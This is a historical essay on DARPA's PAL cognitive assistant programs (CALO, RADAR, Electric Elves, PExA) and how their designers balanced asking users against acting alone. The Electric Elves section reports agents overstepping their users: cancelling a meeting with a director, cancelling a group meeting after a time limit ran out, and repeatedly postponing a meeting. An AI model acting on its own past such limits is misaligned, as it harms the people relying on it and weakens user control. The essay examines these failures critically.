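# Control and trust in DARPA's cognitive assistant programs of the 2000s, and what later assistants kept

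## What the programs were and what they were meant to do

The Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. Starting in 2003, DARPA paid two large teams to build software that would take over part of an office assistant's job, including sorting email, scheduling meetings and gathering papers. The software was meant to get better at these tasks by working alongside one person. SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California, led the team that built CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes). Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh led the work on RADAR (Reflective Agents with Distributed Adaptive Reasoning).

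If an assistant accepts the wrong meeting or sends a colleague a wrong answer, it can waste other people's time and hurt its user's reputation, and the user has to fix the mistake. The builders therefore had to decide when the software could act alone, how a user could limit it, how much it had to explain, and what would lead people to rely on it. Several other DARPA projects of the period, some of them in command posts, faced the same questions. One offshoot of CALO became Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

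### From the 2002 initiative to PAL

PAL began in DARPA's Information Processing Technology Office. An earlier office with nearly the same name ran from 1962 to 1985 and paid for much of the work behind personal computing and the internet. Its first director, J.C.R. Licklider, had imagined people and computers working in a kind of partnership, and the revived office took up that idea in 2002. On June 14, DARPA (2002) announced an initiative in "cognitive systems" and asked researchers to propose software that could reason, learn from experience, explain itself, accept guidance in ordinary language and cope with surprises.

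In *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision*, Brachman and Lemnios (2002), the office's director and deputy director, were concerned first with the complexity of software, not with overworked staff. They wrote that cheap computing power had led engineers to build systems so large that hardly anyone could understand or maintain them. A system that could explain what it was doing and take advice from non-experts would be easier to keep running. Explanation and advice therefore entered the initiative largely as ways to make software manageable. They became ways for a user to control an assistant once the office chose its first application, "assistant" or "associate" systems that would stay with one person for a long time. Brachman and Lemnios gave two examples: an executive assistant that grows more personal with use, and a commander's associate that anticipates needs and removes paperwork.

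In July 2003, DARPA awarded $22 million to SRI and $7 million to Carnegie Mellon, each for the first phase of a five-year contract (DARPA, 2003). SRI shared its work with 20 other institutions, including Boeing, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The programs' names had not yet settled. DARPA then expanded PAL as "Perceptive Assistant that Learns" and CALO as "Cognitive Agent that Learns and Observes". The acronym CALO plays on a Latin word for a soldier's servant. Both teams were to use their own software while they developed it, partly to check that it met requirements for privacy, security and trust.

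DARPA's requirements hardly changed over the years. Its web page for the program, *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)*, still listed the abilities to reason, learn from experience, obey instructions, give explanations and respond soundly to surprise, and added that a system should be able to look back on its own experience. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2005) is more exact. It uses "advice" for instructions ranging from broad policy and goals, through preferences and constraints, to specific directions and what to do if something goes wrong. Users were to give advice in natural dialogue, without menus or programming, and the system would translate it into something a computer could execute. The CALO team later used the word more narrowly, for a standing instruction about how the software should do its tasks or when it must ask first. The same budget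 paper describes PAL systems as asking the user a question whenever their confidence in an inference falls below a threshold.

According to Carnegie Mellon News' *Developing a Cognitive Assistant for the Workplace*, the plan from the start was for RADAR to do some routine tasks by itself, ask for confirmation on others, and produce drafts for the rest that the user could change. The team began with four tasks (email, scheduling, maintaining a website and allocating office space) and planned to compare people working alone, with a human assistant and with the software. The team also wanted RADAR to learn when to interrupt its user and when to hold a question back.

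Both teams worked in three tiers: basic research, an integrated assistant, and versions for military commanders. SRI later took over the lead on RADAR as well. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *DARPA's Impact on AI*, recall that each integrated system had to pass an annual "Go/No-Go" test of how much its performance improved after a week of learning. A test of that design gives a team no obvious credit for an assistant that asks for confirmation at the right moment. Brachman directed the office until 2005 and David Gunning managed PAL, so their praise for the program deserves some discount, but they also call the work of integration "often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive".

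PAL's total cost is hard to establish. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* page describes PAL as a five-year, $150 million project with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. DARPA's budget papers are organized by fiscal year, and their categories changed over time. They show $31.0 million for 2004 and $45.4 million for 2005 on a line that PAL shared with a program on command and intelligence systems. The 2007 edition of DARPA's justification sheet shows $49.5 million for 2006 on that line, by then described as PAL's work. The 2008 edition gives PAL its own line, with $39.2 million for 2007 and $34.1 million for 2008. These amounts total about $199 million, including the other program's share in the early years, so SRI's figure is at least plausible.

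DARPA continued to fund PAL after CALO's five years ended in 2008. Its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) records $27.3 million for 2009, an estimated $26.3 million for 2010 and a request for $16.3 million for 2011, with some of the later work aimed at searching the web. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2011) lists PAL's completion as one reason for a smaller 2012 budget.

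### Why a military agency wanted office assistants

Some defense analysts found it hard to see the military value of software secretaries, according to *DARPA's Digital Flunkies* (2003), a press report on the awards.

DARPA wanted the assistants for military headquarters. A command center needed hundreds of staff to support a few decision-makers, DARPA wrote, and assistants that worked could make it smaller, more mobile and less vulnerable to attack. By 2008 DARPA was also arguing that the armed forces were shrinking while each person's workload kept rising, despite all the information technology the military had bought, and partly because people had to operate and maintain it. Much of a staff officer's day consists of email, briefings and schedules, so an ordinary office was a reasonable place to develop the software. Researchers could also test it on themselves there.

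DARPA presented these as hopes ("if PAL succeeds"). Cutting headquarters staff would also leave fewer people who might notice an assistant's mistakes, so larger cuts would mean relying more on whatever controls the software had. DARPA had tried to develop a military assistant before, in the 1980s. The Pilot's Associate was a software "backseater" for fighter aircraft, but it never reached pilots. Brachman, Gunning and Burke write that its five expert systems gave conflicting advice when they were first integrated.

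### Agents, delegation and explicit plans

In this literature, an agent is software that chooses and carries out actions for a user. Delegation means that the user assigns the agent a task, which it carries out within limits the user has set. In a mixed-initiative system, either side can start the next step, the user by giving an order or the software by making an offer or asking a question. Adjustable autonomy means that the right to make a decision can pass between agent and user as the situation changes. For example, an agent might book routine meetings by itself but hand the decision back to the user when a booking would displace something important.

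CALO carried out tasks using a design called belief-desire-intention, which comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. In this design, "beliefs" are entries in a store of facts, such as that Ana is free on Tuesday or that Tom has not replied. "Desires" are goals, such as having Ana and Tom meet before Friday. The program also has a library of procedures, each listing the goal it serves, when it applies, and its steps. One procedure for arranging a meeting might read shared calendars and propose a time, while another might email everyone to ask when they are free.

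The program runs in a loop. It updates its beliefs with what has just happened, looks up the procedures that fit its current goals and beliefs, picks one as its "intention", and carries out a step of it. It normally keeps to an intention until the procedure succeeds or fails, or until the goal no longer matters, so it doesn't have to reconsider everything at each turn. If a procedure fails because Tom never answers, the program can look for another one that serves the same goal. SRI had been building programs of this type since the 1980s.

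The design is useful for control because the program's choices are explicit. A user can give instructions about a particular choice, such as telling the program never to use the procedure that emails people outside the group, or to ask before moving a meeting with the director. Explicit choices also make the program's behavior easier to explain. Someone who wants to know why nothing has happened can learn that the program is trying to arrange the meeting, has chosen to ask for times, and is waiting for Tom. But these explanations are only as good as the program's stored beliefs. In a learning assistant, many of those beliefs come from statistical guesses about which project an email belongs to or who matters to whom, and such guesses can't be explained as a simple list of steps.

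### The argument the designers inherited

In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether people should hand work to agents at all. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents both sides of a public debate on the question. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland defended direct manipulation, in which users point at visible objects, see the result at once and can reverse it. He argued that people who control a predictable system will take responsibility for what they do with it, while an agent that poses as a person blurs that responsibility and takes away users' sense that they did the job. Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology replied that overloaded people have no choice but to delegate, and that some jobs are unwelcome however good the interface is. She would not repair her own car engine, for example, even if the car made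 it easy. One of her group's agents sold second-hand goods within limits its owner set, such as asking $12 for a CD, going no lower than $9, and finishing within two months. The two positions were closer than the title suggests. Maes held that users must understand an agent and must never feel out of control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting adaptive methods beneath an interface as long as its behavior stayed predictable. This left open how an agent could learn and take initiative while staying predictable, which is roughly the problem PAL's builders took on.

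In 1999 Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, treated the choice between acting and asking as a calculation. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, set out twelve principles, among them that software should allow for uncertainty about what the user wants, time its offers to the user's attention, be easy to start and stop, and do less but do it correctly when in doubt. His test case was LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's Outlook mail program. It estimated from the text of an opened message how likely the user was to want to schedule something. Then it did nothing, asked, or went ahead and filled in a draft appointment. Let B be the benefit of acting, compared with doing nothing, when the user wants the help, and C the cost of acting when the user does not. Acting has the higher expected value than doing nothing once the probability that the user wants the help exceeds

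p* = C / (C + B)

If an unwanted action does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the software should act only when it is more than 75 percent sure the user wants the action. Asking the user usually does less harm than an unwanted action and less good than a wanted one, so it tends to be the best choice when the probability is in the middle. The software then needs two thresholds, one for asking and one for acting. Both rise when the user is concentrating deeply on another task, because an unwanted action does more harm then, and fall when the user is in a hurry and has more to gain from help. LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds themselves.

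The rule's weakness is that someone has to supply values for B and C. This was fairly easy for LookOut, because the worst outcome was an unwanted calendar window and the user still had to save the appointment. It is harder for a message sent in the user's name, because other people may act on it before anyone notices the error. DARPA's 2005 plan to have PAL ask when its confidence was low looks much like Horvitz's rule without the costs. A threshold on confidence alone would treat filing an email and sending one as equally risky.

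### The programs

| Program | Dates | Builders | Intended users | Control question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric Elves | Around 2000 | University of Southern California | The research group that built it | How long should an agent wait for its user before deciding alone? |
| CALO | 2003–2008 | SRI and about 20 partners | Office workers, later military staff | How can a user limit delegated work, and which explanations justify relying on it? |
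| RADAR | From 2003 | Carnegie Mellon, later SRI | Busy managers | Which actions need approval because other people will see them? |
| Command Post of the Future | From the late 1990s | DARPA contractors, then the Army | Commanders and their staffs | Who checks a procedure the software has learned? |
| Deep Green | Late 2000s | DARPA contractors | Army commanders | How far should a commander rely on options and forecasts from software? |
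| Augmented Cognition | Early to mid-2000s | Company and university teams | People working under heavy mental load | May software change what a person sees because of signals from the body? |
| LifeLog | 2003–2004 | None; DARPA cancelled it | Individuals | Who controls a record of someone's life? |

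## Electric Elves: when an agent should stop waiting for its user

Electric Elves was a team of software agents that researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) built for their own office and started running on June 1, 2000. According to ISI, DARPA funded it under Control of Agent-Based Systems, a program that came before PAL. Horvitz had designed LookOut for one person sitting at a computer, who would normally answer a question at once. The Elves served people who might be in a corridor, in traffic or out of town while their colleagues waited for them in a meeting room. An agent that asked its user what to do might get no answer, and the colleagues would lose time waiting.

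### The office and its agents

Each member of the group had a personal agent called Friday, after the servant in *Robinson Crusoe*. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes nine Fridays working alongside a flight tracker, a scheduler and two programs that matched people to tasks or to each other's interests. The agents ran around the clock, and about ten people relied on them heavily from June to December 2000.

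Friday's main job was to get its user to meetings on time, or to warn everyone else. It worked out where the user was from their calendar, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and, outdoors, a GPS receiver attached to a Palm VII handheld. If the user seemed unlikely to arrive, Friday asked them whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let it go ahead, then passed the answer to the other Fridays, which told their own users. Friday sometimes acted without asking. USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001) describes how Milind Tambe, who led the group, got stuck in traffic on a trip to fetch a visitor from the airport. His agent detected from the GPS data that he would be late and postponed his meeting without any action from him.

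The agents also chose speakers for the group's research meetings by auction. Each user's Friday agent could bid for them, stating whether they were able and willing to present. For lunch meetings, the agents picked well-rated dishes from nearby restaurants and faxed in the order. They did this often enough that the owner of a local Subway said he might have to think about marketing to computers.

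The agents ran on coordination software, parts of which CALO later reused. It held each agent to the commitments it shared with the others, such as everyone arriving at a meeting at the same time. These shared commitments made deciding when to ask the user harder than it is with one user and one agent. Friday usually had less information than its user about the user's intentions, which was a reason to ask. But while it waited for a reply, its teammates had no information.

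### The first design and its four failures

The group borrowed its first design from CAP, an earlier program that learned a person's habits in scheduling meetings. Unlike CAP, which gave advice, Friday could act. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how Friday learned. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked its user what to do and whether the user would want it to make such decisions alone in future.

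It built two decision trees from the answers. A decision tree sorts a case by a series of tests, such as how soon a meeting starts, until it reaches a conclusion. One tree predicted what the user would want done, and the other predicted whether the user would want Friday to do it without asking.

Early tests went well, but later, when the second tree led Friday to ask its user, Friday waited indefinitely for a reply. People sat in the meeting room with no news of an absent colleague because that colleague's agent was still waiting for an answer. So the group added a five-minute time limit, after which Friday followed the first tree and acted by itself.

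That helped, and the group put the system into continuous use. Scerri and colleagues list four of the failures that followed:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the director of his division. It had drawn too general a rule from its training examples.
- The Friday belonging to David Pynadath, another member of the group, cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting. The time limit had run out and forced a decision, and the decision was wrong.
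- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. That comes to about four hours. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. Here both faults combined: a rule learned from too few examples, and a time limit that put it into effect.

More training data might eventually have fixed the bad rules, though Scerri and colleagues thought it would take a very large amount. I think the time limit mattered more, because it had a flaw that better rules would have hidden without fixing.

 

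Friday asked its user mainly in the kinds of cases where the user had told it not to decide alone. If the user didn't answer within five minutes, Friday decided anyway, using rules the user had already chosen not to trust.

The five-minute limit also did not suit every situation. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a question at a workstation, about an hour to answer one on a Palm handheld, and about two days to say whether they would give a presentation. If reply times follow the exponential pattern the group later assumed, about 63 percent of workstation replies would arrive within five minutes, but only 8 percent of handheld replies would. The agent would therefore make nearly every decision itself when the user was away from their desk.

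### Strategies in place of a time limit

The group had anticipated some of these failures. Two months before the launch, Scerri, Tambe and colleagues (2000) were already writing about how agents in a human organization should adjust their autonomy, in *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip*. After the failures, the group stopped treating the choice between asking and acting as a single decision and had the agent plan a sequence of steps, which it called a transfer-of-control strategy.

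In this notation, H means that the human controls the decision, and A means that the agent decides. A number in brackets is a time limit in minutes, so H(5)A means "ask the user, wait up to five minutes, then decide". That was the failed design, which became one strategy among many. The important addition was D, an action that changes the arrangement with the rest of the team to allow more time for a decision. For Friday, D usually meant postponing the meeting. The strategy HDHA asks the user, postpones the meeting if no reply comes, leaves the decision with the user for longer, and lets the agent decide only if there is still no answer.

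To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each one from four ingredients:

- The quality of a decision, Q. This is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, so a small chance of a disastrous mistake can make Q very low. The user has one value, Q_H, and the agent another, Q_A.
- The chance of a reply, P(t), which describes how likely the user is to answer at each moment t.
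- The waiting cost, W(t), which is what the team has lost by time t because nobody has decided. It rises until a deadline and then stays level.
- The delay, which has a price, c, and a length, v.

For a strategy that asks the user and takes the decision back at time T, the expected utility is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) · [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + Pr(no reply by T) · [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

The first term covers every moment before time T at which the user might reply, and counts the value of the user's decision minus the loss from waiting until then. The second covers the case where no reply comes by T and the agent decides, after the team has borne the loss from the whole wait.

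A delay turns back the clock on the waiting cost. Suppose Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start. The team is then in the position it was in 15 minutes before the start, when an undecided question did little harm. If the delay happens at time s, the total cost by a later time t is

W(s) + [W(t − v) − W(s − v)] + c

that is, the cost already run up, plus the slower cost that builds up after the clock goes back, plus the price of the delay itself.

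The first of three results from this model is that the agent should take a decision back once the expected cost of waiting any longer exceeds the advantage of the user's decision over its own. If costs rise steadily and the user is just as likely to reply in the next minute as in the last one, that point may never come. The agent should then keep waiting, because the reasons for asking the user still hold. It needs to take control back when costs accelerate, as they do when more and more people are sitting in a meeting room.

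The second result is that a delay is most useful when the user is moderately likely to reply. A user who is very likely to answer soon will answer anyway, and one who is out of reach won't answer in the extra time either. The third is that the best number of delays depends on the situation, though repeated delays usually become less attractive because each postponement of the same meeting annoys people more than the last.

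### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the strategies compare. Ana is late, and her agent has to settle whether her colleagues should start without her. Her decision is worth 10 points and the agent's is worth 2. There is a 0.5 chance that she answers at once. If she doesn't, she won't answer unless the agent delays the meeting. Waiting five minutes subtracts 5 points, and never reaching a decision subtracts 15. Delaying the meeting subtracts 1 point, prevents any further loss from waiting, and gives a 0.6 chance that she answers. If she still doesn't answer, the agent decides.

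Acting alone scores 2. Waiting forever scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5. With a five-minute limit, the agent gets Ana's decision half the time and otherwise makes its own after a wait that cost 5:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (2 − 5) = 3.5

If the agent delays the meeting after those five minutes, it has paid 5 for the wait and 1 for the delay, and has another chance of hearing from her:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 − 6) = 5.4

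Now suppose the agent's decision is worth −20, because it might cancel a meeting with the director. Nothing else changes.

| Strategy | Agent's decision worth 2 | Agent's decision worth −20 |
|---|---|---|
| A: act alone | 2 | −20 |
| H: ask and wait forever | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| H(5)A: ask, then act after five minutes | 3.5 | −7.5 |
| HDHA: ask, delay, ask again, then act | 5.4 | 1 |

The time limit is clearly better than waiting forever in the first case but worse in the second. The two strategies are equal when the agent's decision is worth −10. Below that, a bad decision after five minutes does more harm than no decision. The delay does well in both cases because it leaves a 20 percent chance that the agent will have to decide, down from 50 percent.

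This matches what happened in the office. The five-minute limit was a reasonable rule for small meetings, where Friday's decisions were nearly as good as its user's. For important meetings, Scerri and colleagues estimated that the user's decision could be worth ten times as much as Friday's, and the rule scored very badly.

### Turning the strategies into a working agent

Friday couldn't stick to one strategy because its user moved around, and someone who has returned to their desk is much easier to reach. The group therefore built the calculation into a Markov decision process, a standard way of planning under uncertainty. It lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and a score for what happens along the way. An algorithm called value iteration then finds the action with the best long-run score for each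 situation. The result, called a policy, works like a large lookup table.

For each meeting, Friday's table listed about 2,800 situations, which combined the user's location, the time relative to the meeting, any earlier delays and whether the user had replied. Friday could ask, wait, postpone the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce that the user would or would not attend. The scores rewarded a meeting that took place, and rewarded it more if the user was there. They penalized keeping people waiting, moving the meeting and interrupting the user. A message to a phone carried a larger penalty than a box on a workstation screen. The penalty for a fourth postponement of the same meeting was infinite.

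In an example policy from Chalupsky and colleagues, if the user hasn't arrived by five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do and waits for an answer. If the user still hasn't appeared five minutes after the starting time, Friday postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without permission. This delay does little harm and leaves the larger decision open.

Over the seven months, the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were moved or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes. Group members sent very few emails to say they were running late. Of seven auctions for speakers, the agents settled five and a person settled two, both in unusual circumstances such as a first-time visitor. In one auction, the agents gave the slot to someone whose bid listed him as willing but not capable.

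According to Scerri and colleagues, none of the four failures happened again, and the remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. That is good evidence that the new design suited this office, but it was an easy test in some ways. The users had built the agents or worked beside the people who built them, and nobody compared the group with a similar one that had no agents. The designers had also already seen the worst errors and could set the penalties to prevent them. A wrong cancellation now carried a large penalty and a run of 50 delays was impossible, but the design had no such protection against errors that nobody had thought to penalize.

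The group tested how much the policy depended on its penalties by changing them one at a time and counting the situations in which Friday would ask the user. That number was highest when the penalty for moving a meeting was moderate. When the penalty was low, Friday moved the meeting without asking, since a mistake hardly mattered. When it was high, Friday could rule out moving the meeting, so it had no need to ask. The penalty for keeping colleagues waiting produced a similar curve, but for a more worrying reason. When that penalty was high, Friday made the decision alone, even though its decisions were poor, because waiting for the user risked a slow reply.

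Small changes to the settings made little difference near the values the group used. Elsewhere they could change the policy sharply, especially changes in the value of holding a meeting without the user. Once the expected reply time passed a certain point, Friday went fairly quickly from asking often to asking rarely. An organization that copied the design would have had to check its own settings.

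The group also tested whether complicated strategies were needed outside this one office. It generated random sets of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers with different reply rates and abilities, including one agent that could always answer instantly but made the worst decisions. In 70 percent of cases, the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control. If waiting did little harm, the best plan was generally to hand the decision to the most capable person and wait. If waiting was very harmful, it was to give that person a brief chance and then take the decision back. Longer strategies were mostly useful between those extremes. Because these cases came from the group's own model, they can't confirm that its assumptions are right. The model did reproduce the general pattern of another team's experiments with remotely operated robots, in which more autonomous robots coped better when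 their operators neglected them.

Auctions for speakers were so similar from week to week that the agent could always use the same strategy of leaving the choice with the group's leader for a time, then deciding itself. The group replaced the decision process for auctions with three lines of code. When it replayed three past auctions, the original process and the three-line version closed them within hours of each other.

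The model left out several things that matter in a busy office. It treated each decision separately, although a user who receives ten questions will answer each of them more slowly. It assumed that users' replies were always right. One Friday also couldn't take into account that another was about to postpone the same meeting, which would have made its own question pointless. Finally, the model did not include actions that the user could reverse afterwards. Scerri and colleagues suggested, as future work, letting the agent go ahead and the user undo its decision. Shneiderman had argued for reversible actions in ordinary software.

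### Rules that users could add

Users sometimes wanted a say in when their agent would ask them, but they couldn't be expected to rewrite a table of probabilities, so the group gave them a tool for adding what it called safety constraints. A user could forbid a situation or an action, or require one. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. Others forbade Friday, in particular circumstances, to do anything except ask. A user who knew they would always respond if they were in their office when a meeting began could write that as a rule, so Friday didn't have to learn it from months of examples.

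Friday first ruled out any plan with even a small chance of breaking one of the user's prohibitions. Among the remaining plans, it preferred those that met the most requirements, and it used expected utility only to break ties. If a user's rules left no permitted action in some situation, the planner treated the situation as forbidden and avoided earlier steps that might lead to it. When a prohibition and a requirement conflicted, Friday followed the prohibition, and it had the information to tell the user about the conflict.

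Scerri and colleagues proved that the resulting policy would never break a prohibition if a policy existed that could avoid doing so. This is a much stronger assurance than a high penalty would give, because a large enough benefit can outweigh a penalty. But the proof applies only to the model of the office, which depended on sensors. A rule about what Friday may do while its user is in the office gives no protection if Friday has the wrong location for the user.

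To measure the rules' effect, the group combined all its users' rules, ten distinct ones in total. The ten rules removed 1,180 of 2,760 situations from consideration and cut the number of possible strategies to roughly its square root. They made planning 28 percent faster, and 53 percent faster in the largest version tested. No single user had written as many as ten rules, so most of the agent's behavior still came from the designers' scores.

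This work was partly a reply to Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)* (1994), which asked how a software agent could avoid doing harm when harm is so hard to define. The Elves' constraints avoid the need for a general definition by letting each user name the outcomes they won't accept. That works for harms a user can foresee and describe in the agent's vocabulary of times, places and actions. It does less for the other people at the meeting, who couldn't add rules to someone else's agent.

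By 2003 members of the group were working with Karen Myers of SRI, one of CALO's researchers. In *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents*, Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues (2003) treat user-based and agent-based autonomy as two separate formulations of the problem. The Elves had needed both, because the user's rules set the limits and the agent calculated what to do within them.

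### What the team had not planned for

The mathematics accounted for lost time and bad decisions, but not for much of what bothered people in daily use. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective on the project, includes privacy and social norms among the lessons, along with adjustable autonomy.

Location tracking was the most obvious problem. Friday put its user's whereabouts on a web page, which colleagues often used to find each other. The same people felt that they had lost some privacy, because the page was always up and their own agent constantly monitored them. They also worried about the credit card numbers that the agents stored for ordering lunch. There was no easy way to keep the benefit without the tracking, because an agent that knows less about its user's location has to ask more often or make more mistakes. USC Viterbi reported that DARPA was interested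 in using such agents to keep track of individual soldiers and sailors in large maneuvers.

The Elves also leaked people's ratings of how important a meeting was to them. These ratings help an agent decide whether a meeting can move, but they become embarrassing when the person who called the meeting learns that a colleague rated it low. A human assistant would know to keep the rating private, but the Elves had no model of what information would mean to the person receiving it.

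Users also adapted to their agents. Some arrived a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't mark them as late and postpone the meeting. Others used their agents to avoid putting off colleagues themselves, since it is easier when software delivers the message. Shneiderman had warned that agents would blur responsibility, and some users found this convenient. It also makes the project's figures harder to interpret, because a meeting that Friday postponed "autonomously" may have been one the user was glad to avoid.

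Finally, people were uneasy when learning changed an agent's behavior without warning. The later design still learned some probabilities, such as how likely its user was to arrive on time, and its policy had thresholds, so a small change in an estimate could make the agent act where it used to ask. The new behavior might well be better on average, but users would have to relearn when their agent would ask, and might discover the change only after it had acted. Learning did not, however, change any prohibitions the user had set.

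### The Travel Elves at DARPA

DARPA then became a customer as well as a sponsor. The office version needed detailed access to people's calendars. Installing it at DARPA raised problems of privacy and access to internal services, according to an abstract in *What Went Wrong and Why*, a 2006 collection on failures in AI research. Because of these problems, the researchers instead offered the Travel Elves, which monitored people's trips. It could run entirely outside DARPA and reach travelers through wireless devices such as cell phones.

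The original Elves had already done some of this work for visitors. They tracked a visitor's flight, moved the meeting if the plane was late, and faxed a list of good restaurants to the hotel of anyone arriving the day before. Moving the system outside the organization solved the access problem but left the agents with less information. Without the traveler's calendar, an agent can report that a flight is two hours late, but it can't determine which meeting the delay affects or whom to tell, and those were the decisions worth delegating in the office.

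It also left the agents dependent on other people's websites. In 2000 few airlines or restaurants offered data in a form meant for software, so the Elves used small programs called wrappers to extract facts from ordinary web pages. Chalupsky and colleagues report that even a minor change in a page's layout could break a wrapper. Their software therefore learned what correct data looked like, for example that a street address usually starts with a number followed by a capitalized word. If a page's data stopped fitting the pattern, the software could look for the pattern elsewhere on the page and learn new extraction rules. Flight times are harder to check this way, because they are expected to change and a wrong time has the same format as a correct one.

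*Beyond the elves: Making intelligent agents intelligent* (Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues, 2008) says the deployment "did not go exactly as planned". The lessons the team drew from it led them into new research. The clearest setback for control came before the Travel Elves had sent any messages. DARPA had funded agents to manage an office but could not give them the access they needed to manage its own.

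## CALO's task assistant: delegation, advice and unrequested help

The Project Execution Assistant (PExA) was the part of CALO that carried out tasks and managed its user's time. Milind Tambe, who had led the Electric Elves group, designed it with Karen Myers of SRI and researchers from several universities. They considered the Elves the closest earlier system to PExA, but thought its agents did too little for each user. The Elves agent Friday could move a meeting, but it did not manage its user's time in detail, learn personal preferences or give explanations.

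PExA mostly waited for its user to assign it a task, whereas Friday watched over meetings without being told to. PExA's designers had office workers in mind, who usually know how to do their jobs but have too much to do and keep track of. A person with failing memory may need software that watches and steps in when something goes wrong, but office workers can decide what needs doing and which parts they are comfortable handing over, as they would with a well-trained human assistant. The software comes back to them for information or to confirm an important decision.

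The designers wanted the assistant to have four qualities:

- **Directable:** it accepts instructions about what to do, what not to do, and how.
- **Personalizable:** it learns its user's preferences and adapts to them.
- **Teachable:** its user can easily give it new procedures or correct old ones.
- **Transparent:** it can explain briefly what it is doing and why, which was the job of a separate explanation component.

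Users gave PExA tasks through a to-do list named Towel. They could pick from a menu of tasks the software could perform, or type an informal description such as "Schedule project review" and choose from a list of tasks that might help. In 2007 Towel produced that list by simple keyword matching. Each task had its own window for questions and answers, because an earlier version with one shared window had confused test users.

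### One conference registration

The designers illustrated PExA with a scenario about Helen, who runs a research project. She asks PExA to register her for an artificial intelligence conference.

PExA first checks whether the task is feasible by calculating bounds on how much each way of carrying it out would cost. The task can't succeed as it stands if Helen has less than the cheapest option requires, while she can afford any option if she has enough for the most expensive. Here PExA warns her that she doesn't have enough money for the trip.

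PExA then suggests that she cancel a trip to another conference, postpone buying a laptop, or apply for a travel grant from her department. Helen is confident of getting the grant, so she tells PExA to apply for it and to go on with the registration in the meantime.

PExA has several ways to pay the conference fee. Helen has told it to have the company prepay whenever there is time. There is enough time here, so it sends a request to the procurement office without asking her again.

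No confirmation arrives, but a monitoring component has been tracking the task with a probabilistic model of how its steps usually go. It uses particle filtering, which runs many simulated copies of the task and gives more weight to those that match what has happened so far. If copies carrying 30 percent of the weight finish in time, the estimated chance of success is 30 percent. The monitor can warn the rest of PExA when this chance falls below a threshold or the task looks likely to miss its deadline.

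PExA eventually judges the risk of missing the deadline too high and recommends paying with Helen's credit card. She agrees, and PExA makes the payment, cancels the company's prepayment and starts her reimbursement claim. When she later asks where her money is, PExA tells her that reimbursement usually takes five working days and only three have passed. Once the money is overdue, it tells her so and emails the travel office to find out why.

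PExA asks Helen about her budget and her credit card. It contacts procurement and the travel office without asking, although other people see both messages. That division is sensible for this task, and Helen didn't have to work it out herself. The people who wrote PExA's procedures had built in points where it would ask for input, and her own instructions could add more. A user who gave no instructions would be relying on the procedure writers' judgment.

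PExA also could not have made the payment in this scenario. In 2007 it could change calendars, send email and look things up on the web, but it only simulated purchases and conference registrations. Real payments would have made some steps harder. For example, if procurement had paid the fee without sending a confirmation, paying by card and then cancelling the prepayment could have left the conference with two payments.

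### When the user's requests conflict

The designers expected problems like Helen's budget problem to happen often. Myers and Yorke-Smith (2005), in *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation to an Assistive User Agent*, allowed for users who delegate tasks that are inconsistent with each other, impossible to carry out, or both. Their agent had to decide jointly which requests to take on and whether to change what it was already doing.

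According to *A Soft COP Model for Goal Deliberation in a BDI Agent*, by Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, most agent programs of the time avoided this problem by adopting every goal they received and dropping one only if it ran into trouble. Their paper extends the 2005 model. It separates candidate goals, which the user would like, from adopted goals, which the agent has accepted. For example, a user may want to interview Alice at nine on Monday and also to interview Bob at that time. Both can be candidate goals, but the agent shouldn't adopt both.

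A set of adopted goals has to meet four conditions:

- **Self-consistency:** the goals don't contradict each other.
- **Coherence:** they are consistent with each other given what the agent believes about the world.
- **Feasibility:** the agent can achieve them all with the plans it has, alongside the work it has already committed to.
- **Reasonableness:** they make sense for this user in the present situation.

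Reasonableness differs from the others because a request can be possible and still be a mistake. Thangarajah and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a laptop, forgets, and asks for another one the next day. The second request might be normal for someone in procurement, but for most office workers it is probably an error, and the agent should check before buying another computer. To recognize this, the agent needs someone to supply background knowledge about how often people in different jobs buy laptops.

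When a new request breaks one of the conditions, Thangarajah and colleagues' agent can reject it, put it on hold, suspend or drop an old goal, change an old goal so that both fit, or take on an extra goal that removes the conflict, such as Helen's travel grant. They argue that rejecting every request that doesn't fit would give too much weight to the goals the agent already has.

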